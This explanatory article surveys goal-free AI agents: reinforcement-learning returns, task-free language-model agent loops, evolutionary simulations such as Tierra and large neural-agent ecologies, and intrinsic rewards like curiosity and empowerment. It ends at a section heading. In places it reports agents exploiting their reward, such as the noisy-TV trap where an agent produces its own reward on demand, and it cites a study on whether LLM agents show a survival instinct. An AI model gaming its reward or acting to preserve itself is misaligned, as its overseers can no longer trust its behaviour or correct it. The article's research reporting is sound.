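# AI agents in persistent environments without explicit goals or victory conditions

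## What it means for an agent to have no explicit goal

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, such as a chessboard, a warehouse, a folder of files or a simulated town, and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Most agents receive an explicit goal, and their operators (the people or organisations that run and control the agents and their environment) judge them by whether they achieve it. Some researchers instead give agents no such goal, place them in persistent environments, which keep their state and continue running after a task or match ends, and watch what they do.

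Google DeepMind became known for programs that beat people at Go and StarCraft. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes that work as proof that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". The laboratory has now adopted EVE Online as a research environment. EVE Online is a space simulation with no winner, in which players have shared and shaped a single universe since 2003.

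"No explicit goal" is a loose phrase, however, and it covers several quite different situations. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### Rewards, episodes and tasks that never end

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. In the basic cycle described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent keeps an internal state and uses a rule, called its policy, to choose an action based on that state. The environment responds with a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. A reward is a number that scores an action in a given state. Within this framework, the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. An extrinsic reward is one that the designer defines from outside the agent.

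In slides for their *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number can represent everything people mean by a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". They add that a goal must lie outside the agent's direct control and that the agent must be able to measure its success.

An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends in a terminal state, after which the environment resets. A game of chess is an episode, and Murphy treats a conversation with a chatbot as one too. In an episodic task, the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible before the end. A continuing task has no end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature of a data centre.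 The sum of rewards in such tasks can grow to infinity, and an infinite total doesn't help compare a good policy with a mediocre one.

The usual remedy is to discount later rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Gₜ is the return from time t onwards, rₜ is the reward at time t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite. Murphy points out that discounting amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step. An agent that acts ten times a second with γ at 0.95 in effect plans as if it had about two seconds left. Discounting therefore treats a world without an ending as if it had one, and the choice of γ can change what the agent does. Naik and colleagues imagine an agent that can turn left for an immediate reward of 1 or turn right for a reward of 2 five steps later.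 At the moment of choice, the later reward is worth about 0.06 with γ at 0.5 and about 1.9 with γ at 0.99.

The alternative is to maximise the average reward per step:

r̄(π) = Σₛ dπ(s) · rπ(s)

Here π is the policy, dπ(s) is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state s, and rπ(s) is its expected reward there. A distant reward counts as much as a near one. Naik and colleagues prefer this measure because it ranks any two policies, whereas discounted values often do not, since one policy may do better from some states and worse from others. When the agent's neural network cannot represent a policy that is best from every state, discounted values then give no way to choose between the two. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that discounting favours short-term gains, which is the wrong bias for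 a system meant to run indefinitely. Naik's *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (2024) still calls the average-reward approach under-studied.

Taking away the endings makes learning harder in practice as well. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested four well-known algorithms on five simulated-robot tasks with the resets removed, using ten runs of 3 million steps for each algorithm on each task. On three of the tasks, no algorithm learned to perform reasonably well in most runs. Results mostly improved when the world reset at random, with a small probability at each step. One algorithm improved by 1,384 per cent on a swimming robot.

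Resets help partly by moving the robot out of bad positions that it has not learned to leave. They also keep its readings within a familiar range. Without resets, the angle of the swimmer's front tip drifted from 0 to −50 radians, so the algorithm kept receiving unfamiliar readings even though the body was in an ordinary posture. When the team rewrote the angle so that full turns no longer counted, three of the algorithms improved by 347 to 1,608 per cent.

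*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) extends the idea of an endless task by defining a setting in which the best agents never stop learning, rather than settling on a good policy. But in all of this work the agent still has a goal, because it receives a reward at every step even though its task never ends.

### The loop of a language-model agent

An agent built on a large language model works by reading and writing text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt, the text the model responds to. According to InfoQ (2026), the prompt combines general instructions, a list of tools the agent can use, and input such as files, details of the local environment and the user's message. If the model's response requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds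 the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn may include many such rounds. It ends with a message to the user, which OpenAI describes as a "termination state", and control returns to the user.

Memory in such a system consists largely of what goes back into the prompt. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave their agent a short-term and a long-term memory. The short-term memory held every message of the current run and was cleared when the run ended. The long-term memory was a file that the agent could write to and read in later runs. Anything the agent didn't write down was lost. Sometimes it finished a task without recording that it had, and set itself the same task again on the next run.

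The usual agent loop has a goal built into it. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settles on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He explains, in a passage quoted by the website Conffab, that "to achieve a goal" means the loop has a stopping condition.

Removing an agent's goal also removes its stopping condition. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in a loop of this kind, with persistent memory and no imposed task. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) gives the system prompt as "You have no external task and can do what you want". These programs are not agents by Willison's definition, but they are by the broader one, under which an agent observes, acts and affects what it observes next.

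### Three things that can be missing

A claim that an agent has no goal can be about its world, its instructions or its training. The world may have no victory condition, which is a state that the rules count as a win and that ends the contest. The instructions may name no task to complete, in which case the run is called task-free operation. The training may have used no extrinsic reward.

An agent can lack a task, an extrinsic reward or a victory condition while having the other two. An agent that learned by reinforcement to cool a data centre has a task and an extrinsic reward, but it can never win. A language model that is given a chess program and told to do as it likes has no assigned task, although checkmate still ends the game and the model's training included rewards. A robot that learned to move by seeking out surprising observations, with no score from its designers, can later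 be ordered to win a race. It then has a task and a finish line, but no extrinsic reward in its history.

| Case | Victory condition in the world | Assigned task | Extrinsic reward in training | What still gives behaviour a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine that learned by self-play | Yes, checkmate | Yes, win the game | Yes, for wins and losses | The win |
| Player in EVE Online | No | None from the game itself | Depends on the player | The player's own plans, other players, the market |
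| Simulated organism that must eat | No | No | None, if survival alone decides which organisms reproduce | Organisms that fail to eat die out |
| Language model told it may do what it wants | No | No | Usually yes, before release | Habits from training, the wording of the prompt |
| Simulated citizen with a job description and an energy bill | No | Yes, though the duties never finish | Usually yes, before release | The job, and the need to pay |

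Several entries depend on details that a short description tends to leave out. The chess row describes a program like Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. An older engine with hand-written rules for judging positions may never have been trained, but it still pursues checkmate. For EVE Online, the game determines only the first column. A human player arrives with plans or takes orders from an alliance, while a program playing the game might have learned from a reward for profit or without any reward. The organism would belong in a different row if its designer awarded points for food.

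Language models are the easiest case to misread, because a model told that it is free to do what it wants has usually already been trained with a good deal of extrinsic reward. Developers commonly apply reinforcement learning to these models before release, and Murphy's overview covers several methods, including rewards learned from human feedback and rewards for answers that a program can verify.

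The simulated citizen lives in an open world that nobody can win, but it still has a task because its job description names things to do. It is less clear whether its energy bill also gives it a goal. A reward in training changes the policy itself, whereas a bill that arrives while the agent is running typically leaves the underlying model unchanged and alters only the prompt or the actions the environment allows. Whether the citizen works to pay the bill then depends on how the model already tends to respond to being told its account is empty.

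### Whether an agent can be without a goal at all

Every row of the table has an entry in the last column, and a sceptic will take this as proof that goal-free agents do not exist. Even when nobody writes a reward, selection removes the organisms that behave poorly, and the survivors act as though they were trying to eat. Training makes some responses likelier than others before anyone assigns a task. A prompt is never empty either, since even "You can do what you want" is addressed to a system that has learned to follow instructions.

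Nachkov and colleagues accept much of this. They write that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because an agent's design and system prompt always constrain the goals it sets, however vague the prompt. Their experiment supports this. The software told the agent to propose a task whenever the user gave none, and the system prompt encouraged it to be curious. The agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers, all common exercises in the text on which such models train. A larger model than the one they used, Qwen3-4B, might choose more interesting projects, but its training would still influence its choices.

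Szeider's experiment removes the instruction to propose a task, and his slides conclude that "whatever emerges comes from the model". The sceptic can agree, since training shaped the model.

If the argument is only that something always pushes behaviour in one direction or another, it is true, but it is equally true of a river. If the argument is that every agent maximises some reward, it is trivially true, because any fixed policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it picks in each state and 0 for every other action. Such a goal only redescribes the behaviour, so no behaviour could count against it. It also fails Sutton and Barto's conditions, because it doesn't exist apart from what the agent does and gives the agent nothing to measure its success against. Survival is a better candidate, because starvation lies outside the organism's control, and an organism that can sense its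 own energy has a rough measure of how it is doing.

An agent can have real aims that nobody has stated, but operators can't read and rewrite these in the same way as a stated goal. Nachkov and colleagues tried to steer their agent by asking for more novel tasks. It adjusted its choices on the next run, but it did not store the request, and the effect soon disappeared.

Agents without explicit goals are also harder to evaluate. We can judge a chess engine by whether it wins and rank any two warehouse policies by average reward. No comparable score exists for an agent that picks its own projects, because nobody has said what would count as failure. Nachkov and colleagues call evaluating such agents an open challenge and offer only qualitative observations of their own.

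The case is weaker for prediction. Stated goals are less useful for predicting behaviour than one might hope. The agent choosing between left and right behaves differently depending on γ, even though its rewards stay the same. Implicit aims can also produce quite regular behaviour. Szeider describes the behaviour of his task-free agents as stable and specific to each model, so an operator who has watched a model before may have a fair idea of what it will do next. But that idea is based on observation, and there is little reason to trust it once the prompt changes. Nachkov and colleagues' agent did not look through the files around it unless the system prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often got stuck reading the same files repeatedly.

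## Survival and selection in place of a reward

A population of simulated organisms that must eat to stay alive can become good at finding food even if there is no reward and no organism changes its policy during its lifetime. Organisms that gather more energy leave more copies of themselves, and the copies inherit the parent's policy with small random changes. Over generations, the policies that help organisms survive and reproduce become common.

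### One generation, step by step

Suppose a world has enough food for 100 agents. Ninety are stayers, which eat only what grows on their own square, and ten are seekers, which also walk to adjacent squares. Over its life, an agent uses 10 units of energy to stay alive and another 4 to produce each offspring.

A stayer gathers 18 units, uses 10 and has 8 left, enough for two offspring. A seeker gathers 26, uses 10 plus 4 for walking and has 12 left, enough for three. The parents then die, leaving 180 young stayers and 30 young seekers in a world that can feed 100. If starvation takes the same proportion of both, about 86 stayers and 14 seekers survive to start the next generation.

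If p is the seekers' share in one generation, their share in the next is

p′ = 3p / (3p + 2(1 − p))

The share rises from 10 per cent to 14, 20, 27, 36, 46 and 56 per cent over the first six generations, and reaches 87 per cent after ten.

The program never compares the two strategies, so the ratio of 3 to 2 appears only when an observer counts the offspring. The ratio also changes once seekers are common, because they strip the neighbouring squares of food. If each seeker then gathers only 22 units, it raises two offspring, just like a stayer, and the two strategies' shares of the population stop changing. A designer who awarded one point per unit of food would still rank seekers above stayers, by 22 to 18.

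Selection can only sort strategies that already exist. New ones come from mutation, a random error in copying the parent's policy.

### Tierra

In most evolutionary simulations, the simulator selects organisms by criteria its designer chose and copies them. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, considered such systems a dead end. In his alternative, Tierra, the organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves.

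Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, began with a single program of 80 instructions in a block of memory with room for 60,000. The program finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and subtracts the addresses to get its length. It reserves a free block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time and splits off the copy, which starts running. Processor time, which programs get in short turns, represents energy, and memory represents space. When memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make errors move up the queue. About one bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. After some 400,000 instructions had run, the memory held about 375 copies of the ancestor.

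Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One flipped bit could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra only stopped programs from overwriting one another, not from reading and running each other's code, so a 45-instruction parasite could copy itself using the routine of a nearby 80-instruction host. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles.

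Programs of 79 instructions then appeared that resisted these parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. An 80-instruction "hyper-parasite", which differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions, drove the parasites extinct by taking over their processor time to copy itself. Its 61-instruction successors could reproduce only beside their own kind, and 27-instruction cheats exploited them by settling between them. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that the whole sequence took about a billion instructions, and that some programs cut the work of copying themselves by a factor of 5.75.

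Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator, with no evolutionary potential in mind. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told Messenger, the university's magazine. But he did set the conditions, including how processor time depended on a program's length. Giving every program the same slice favoured short ones. The ban on overwriting mattered even more. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) calls it a critical design decision because it allowed prolonged evolution, which had not occurred in earlier systems without such protection.

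### Neural networks on a simulated beach

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, replaced Ray's programs with small neural networks and made the world much larger. Their runs in a world of 1,024 by 1,024 squares started with 32,768 agents, and some sustained more than 60,000. Harvard's Kempner Institute presented the work to a general audience in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), which shows a world of the same size with 10,000 agents.

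Bejjani and colleagues call their setup an ecological game. They take the usual mathematical model of several agents acting in one environment, remove the reward function and add a record of which agents are alive and who their parents are.

Each agent needs water, energy and biomass. Every action uses energy and water. Energy grows slowly on loose biomass, but total biomass never changes. An agent must collect a surplus before it can reproduce. Agents that use more than they have lose health, aging also weakens them, and they drop whatever they are carrying when they die. An agent can rest, turn, step forward, eat any of the three resources, reproduce or attack. A full-strength attack kills every agent in the three-by-three block ahead.

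All agents sense their own condition and the resources on their square. Some also have a compass, and some of those can also see the seven-by-seven patch around them. The networks have no memory and, in most runs, about 22,000 parameters. A child receives its parent's parameters with random noise added, and nothing else changes a policy.

The most striking results come from a 256-by-256 beach world, with water on one side and land on the other. In a run without compasses, agents multiplied in the water, but some wandered ashore, couldn't find the way back and died. Their bodies moved biomass from the sea to the land. After 50,000 steps, the loose biomass on land had nearly doubled, and the last agent died at around step 185,000. In a matching run with compasses, at around step 150,000, some agents began travelling inland to eat and then returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by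 step 200,000, and the population lasted for the full 2 million steps.

Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining and count it as present when loose biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak. They ran four trials for each combination of sensors and world size:

| World | Starting agents | Compass: mining | Compass: extinct | No compass: mining | No compass: extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
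| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four trials is a small sample, but a further comparison of 192 runs supports the same conclusion. Populations in 128-by-128 worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in 512-by-512 worlds, and mining arose about six times as fast in the larger worlds. One sentence in the paper's main text says mining arose sooner in small worlds, but the detailed analysis shows the opposite. The 10 per cent threshold does hide a difference in the extent of mining. In the largest world, the first bout removed only about 14 per cent of the biomass on land, compared with 45 per cent in the 256-by-256 world.

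To test whether a large world simply behaves like many small ones side by side, with more chances for a lucky mutation, the team divided the same total area and number of starting agents among 4 large, 16 medium or 64 small beaches. Mining appeared on all 4 large beaches and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable on the small ones, where many populations died out. The starting number of agents made little difference on a map of fixed size, because every population soon reached the size that the resources could support. John quotes the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, as saying that a larger population is "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on".

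Vision changed how agents found food. In a 512-by-512 ocean, populations of agents that could see averaged about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for agents with only a compass. The agents that could see spent 26 per cent of their time moving and 53 per cent eating, compared with 42 and 40 per cent for the others. When the team cut the view to three by three squares, the average population fell to about 10,300 and varied widely between runs. A nine-by-nine view gave no gain over seven by seven.

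The evidence for predation is weaker. Sighted agents in that ocean attacked about a third as often as blind ones and killed roughly 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents. But one attack can kill several agents, and blind agents sometimes crowded together, which made them easy to hit. In the smaller oceans, some blind populations had higher kill rates than sighted ones. Bejjani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes.

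### Survival as a hidden objective

One can object that these worlds do have an objective, because a designer who deletes agents when their energy runs out has defined success, even if the rule is called physics. Experiments give this objection some support, since the rules of the world shape what evolves. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage done by an attack, attacks became rarer and populations grew.

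Some newer systems come even closer to having a score. *Computational Life* (2024) showed that self-copying programs can arise from random ones without an explicit measure of fitness. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) adds mathematical problems, and programs that solve them interact with others more often. The system itself never copies programs, so reproduction still has to arise by chance, but the paper acknowledges that the bias "induces a fitness landscape", meaning that it makes some programs more likely to spread than others.

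*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes its platform as free of any fitness function, but the claim is debatable. The platform rejects organisms whose genomes take too much energy to maintain. It then picks survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability of interactions. It also restores old genomes from an archive when variety falls. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), Sharma replies that the energy limit is only a minimum requirement, since an organism gains nothing by staying further below it. This is a fair defence of the limit, but it does not address the comparison, which ranks organisms on qualities the designer chose.

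Ray's answer is better. He accepts that Tierra has an implicit fitness function, which favours programs that copy themselves with less processor time. But because the programs do the copying themselves, a program's fitness depends on its surroundings, including the other programs. The 45-instruction parasite thrives among 80-instruction hosts and cannot reproduce without them, so a fixed score for programs in isolation would not capture its success.

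Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants than its neighbours do now, even if that leads to extinction later, so it does not optimise for survival the way a reward-trained agent's learning optimises for reward. On the beach without compasses, each death ashore removed biomass from the sea. The loss hurt every lineage equally, so competition between lineages did not protect against it, and the whole population starved. Ray saw two communities die after their programs had grown so long that mutations probably spoiled almost every copy.

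Survival is an objective in these worlds in the sense that it selects among agents, and designers influence that selection when they write the rules. But no agent is given survival as a target to pursue or learn from. The same can't be assumed of the language-model agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), because they were already trained when they were placed in a world where agents consume energy and no survival goal is stated.

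### Worlds that stop producing anything new

Artificial worlds also tend to run out of novelty. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that Tierra and Avida, a similar platform, produced a rich variety of organisms at first but gradually stopped producing new ones. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) says the same of Tierra. Ray had defined life as self-replication plus open-ended evolution, in which new forms keep appearing, and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* concludes that his programs do not meet this definition. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) still describes continuing evolution as difficult to produce.

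In twelve experimental runs of 10,000 generations, Sharma gradually removed a score for gathering energy. Seven runs stayed active, with at least a tenth of genetic changes lasting more than 500 generations, but in all seven the complexity of behaviour levelled off within the same narrow range.

She then let organisms release a long-lasting chemical into their surroundings, to test whether being able to alter their world would keep them evolving. In ten of the twenty runs, the organisms used the energy needed to release the chemical, but the software left the world unchanged. After 50,000 generations, complexity had not grown in either group, which is good evidence that the chemical made no difference in this system.

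Part of the dispute is about measurement. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to define open-ended evolution, and that some statistics for detecting it make sense only in Avida. A short run can also make a pause in evolution look like its end. In Ray's longer runs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over within another 1 or 2 million. Ray did not see the communities of longer programs move on to a substantially different range of sizes, even in runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions.

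Another reply is that the worlds have been too small. Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Microcosmos* that simulators with realistic physics have not scaled to the populations that open-ended evolution needs. Their faster engine simulates elastic filaments swimming through a thick fluid, but long-term evolution in it remains a goal. The Kempner results show that size helps useful behaviour appear and last, but not that new behaviour keeps appearing. In one of the largest beach worlds, biomass built up again after agents had cleared it, and groups of agents redeveloped mining, which the population had already evolved once.

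Sharma's latest experiments change the genome instead. The organisms' networks can now grow, the software shields new designs from immediate competition, and the environments evolve as well. Over 5,000 generations, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467. A run capped at 52 nodes stalled at generation 1,200, which suggests that growth matters. But Sharma could remove 80 per cent of the large network's connections before its performance suffered. She takes this to mean that useful functions are spread throughout the network, but it could equally mean that much of the growth was unnecessary. The detailed tests also rest on a single random seed and half as many generations as the runs that hit the ceiling.

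## Rewards that agents generate for themselves

Selection changes behaviour between generations, so it does not help a single agent learn during its lifetime. Such an agent needs a training signal. If no designer supplies a score, the software can compute one from the agent's own experience, for instance from how badly the agent predicted its next observation. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, and the agent learns from it much as it would from an extrinsic reward. The designer still picks the formula but does not specify which states of the world the agent should bring about.

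### Prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. The agent has a model of what the next moment will look like, and its reward is the size of the model's error:

rₜ = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here sₜ₊₁ is the next state, φ is a neural network that condenses a screen image into a short list of features, φ̂ is the model's prediction of the next state's features from the current features and the chosen action, and η scales the reward. As the model learns one part of the world, its prediction error there shrinks, and so does the reward. The policy then shifts towards places that the model cannot yet predict.

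Predicting every pixel would work badly because leaves moving in a breeze would keep the prediction error high forever. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained φ to infer, from two consecutive images, which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves' movement does not help identify that action, so φ can leave it out.

They tested the method in a nine-room maze built on the game Doom, with a single extrinsic reward for reaching a vest 270 steps away. A standard algorithm never learned to reach it, while the same algorithm with the curiosity reward succeeded every time. In Super Mario Bros., with no reward from the game, the agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. It could not get past a pit 38 per cent of the way through, because jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses and an agent that always falls in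 gets no signal that anything lies beyond.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to 54 environments and hid the signal that a game had ended. With Pathak's features, the agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the 48 Atari games. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well partly because game designers arrange levels so that progress brings new sights. Where points and novelty don't go together, a curious agent can score worse than a random one.

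The agents also avoided dying, although death carried no penalty. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which their models already predicted well, so it earned them little reward. Their apparent survival drive therefore depended on the reset. In a persistent environment with no restart, such an agent would have reason to avoid death only because it would miss later rewards.

Curiosity rewards can also run out as an agent becomes familiar with a persistent world. Pathak and colleagues took a policy trained on Mario's first level and continued training it on the third, still with curiosity as its only reward. The average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98. The agent had reached a point it could not pass, and the stretch before that point had become too familiar to produce much reward. With almost no reward left, the policy slowly degraded, which Pathak and colleagues compare to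 boredom.

### Visit counts and random network distillation

A simpler intrinsic reward pays for visiting states that the agent has rarely visited:

iₜ = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Some researchers use 1/n(s), which falls faster. Either version drives the agent towards the least familiar places, but only if states recur. In a video game, almost every screen differs from every other in some detail, so nearly every count stays at one.

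Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a substitute for counting. They gave a neural network random parameters, froze it, and trained another network to copy its outputs on the images that the agent had seen. The reward is the copying error:

iₜ = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

where x is the observation, f the frozen network and f̂ the copy, with trainable parameters θ. The outputs of f mean nothing in themselves. But the copy is accurate on familiar images and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error behaves like a rough visit count.

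The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. Agents with only the copying reward consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. The team then trained agents on the game's points and the intrinsic reward together, and compared them with agents trained on points alone:

| Game | Points only | Points and prediction error | Points and random network | Average human |
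|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Once these agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often began interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the intrinsic reward for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. An intrinsic reward can therefore lead an agent to seek hazards as well as avoid them.

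The method also fails at long-range planning. To finish the level, the agent must save two of its four keys for the last two doors, but the reward for doing so is too small to outweigh the immediate gain from opening nearer doors.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) refines the bonus by replacing the fixed target with samples from a normal distribution. This makes the bonus more consistent and makes it possible to calculate how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold in practice, because a neural network tends to give similar states similar targets.

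### The television that never becomes boring

Prediction error has a well-known flaw as a reward, called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a maze contains a television, and pressing a button switches it to one of 16 channels at random. The agent cannot learn to predict the channel, so it keeps getting rewarded for pressing the button.

The arithmetic is easiest with a version of the reward based on probabilities:

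rₜ = −log₂ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)

where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what it actually saw. Even a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/16, so every press earns log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A corridor that the model has learned perfectly earns nothing. In general, the expected reward under a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Learning removes the error that comes from ignorance and leaves the error that comes from chance, so an agent that has learned everything else does best by standing at the television.

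In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues built such a television into a maze, with an action for changing the channel and a reward at the far end. Learning slowed drastically, although in some runs the agent eventually reached the reward consistently. Pathak's features did not prevent the problem, even though they had worked in an earlier test in which white noise covered 40 per cent of the image. This is probably because the white noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, while a change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. The television also breaks Sutton and Barto's condition that a goal must lie outside the agent's direct control, since the agent can produce its own reward on demand.

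Noise can trap an agent even in an environment without a television. The Atari games in the table sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. This helps explain its score of 400.

Random network distillation avoids this problem because the frozen network always gives the same output for the same image. Both rooms and all 16 channels therefore become familiar. A screen of static is harder because each frame is a new image, so the bonus can persist until the copying network learns to treat all static alike. Pathak and colleagues raise the same objection to visit counts.

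Another remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions:

rₜ = (error before learning) − (error after learning)

An agent's prediction error for a fair coin is the same before and after learning, so tossing the coin earns no reward on average. This reasoning holds for noise that nobody could learn to predict. In practice, though, the software has to estimate a small improvement from a limited number of random outcomes, and a lucky streak can look like progress. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew about rewarding learning progress but wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new method, Learning Progress Monitoring, but still describes robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

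### Empowerment in a five-state world

It is useful to own a corkscrew even when there is no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a reward for having options, which Klyubin and colleagues had proposed in 2005. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and H is entropy. The mutual information I measures how much the action reveals about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses that influence. In a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach.

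Take a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and walls block both ends. Square 5 is a pit, and an agent that enters it can never leave. From square 3, two moves can take the agent to any of the five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The other values follow in the same way:

| Square | Reachable in one move | Empowerment | Reachable in two moves | Empowerment |
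|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.58 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.58 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.58 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.00 |
| 5 (pit) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that looks two moves ahead walks to the middle square and stays there. It avoids the pit even though falling in carries no penalty, because a state with no options has zero empowerment. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. If the agent looks only one move ahead, squares 2, 3 and 4 are equally good, and it has no reason to keep away from the edge.

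A count-based agent behaves very differently in this corridor. Suppose it has visited each of the first four squares nine times. A tenth visit to any of them would earn a reward of 0.32, while a first visit to the pit would earn 1. If the agent is on square 4 and looks only one step ahead, it will walk into the pit.

Unlike prediction error, empowerment favours a working television remote over one that picks channels at random. If the agent can only press the random button or leave it alone, its choice can convey at most 1 bit, however many channels there are. If the remote works and has a button for each of the 16 channels, the agent's choice can convey 4 bits.

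Salge and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not encourage exploration. The agent on square 3 has no reason to find out what lies behind a wall. It also won't carry out a task that would leave it with few options. The calculation grows quickly too, since an agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves.

Researchers are still adapting the empowerment measure. Most calculations assume that the agent chooses its sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on what has happened so far, because it measures the influence of a person who can see the results while acting. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several agents that affect one another.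 Its version also includes a sensor, which selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. Someone has to choose that sensor, and an agent that measures influence over its own position will behave differently from one that measures influence over its neighbours.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

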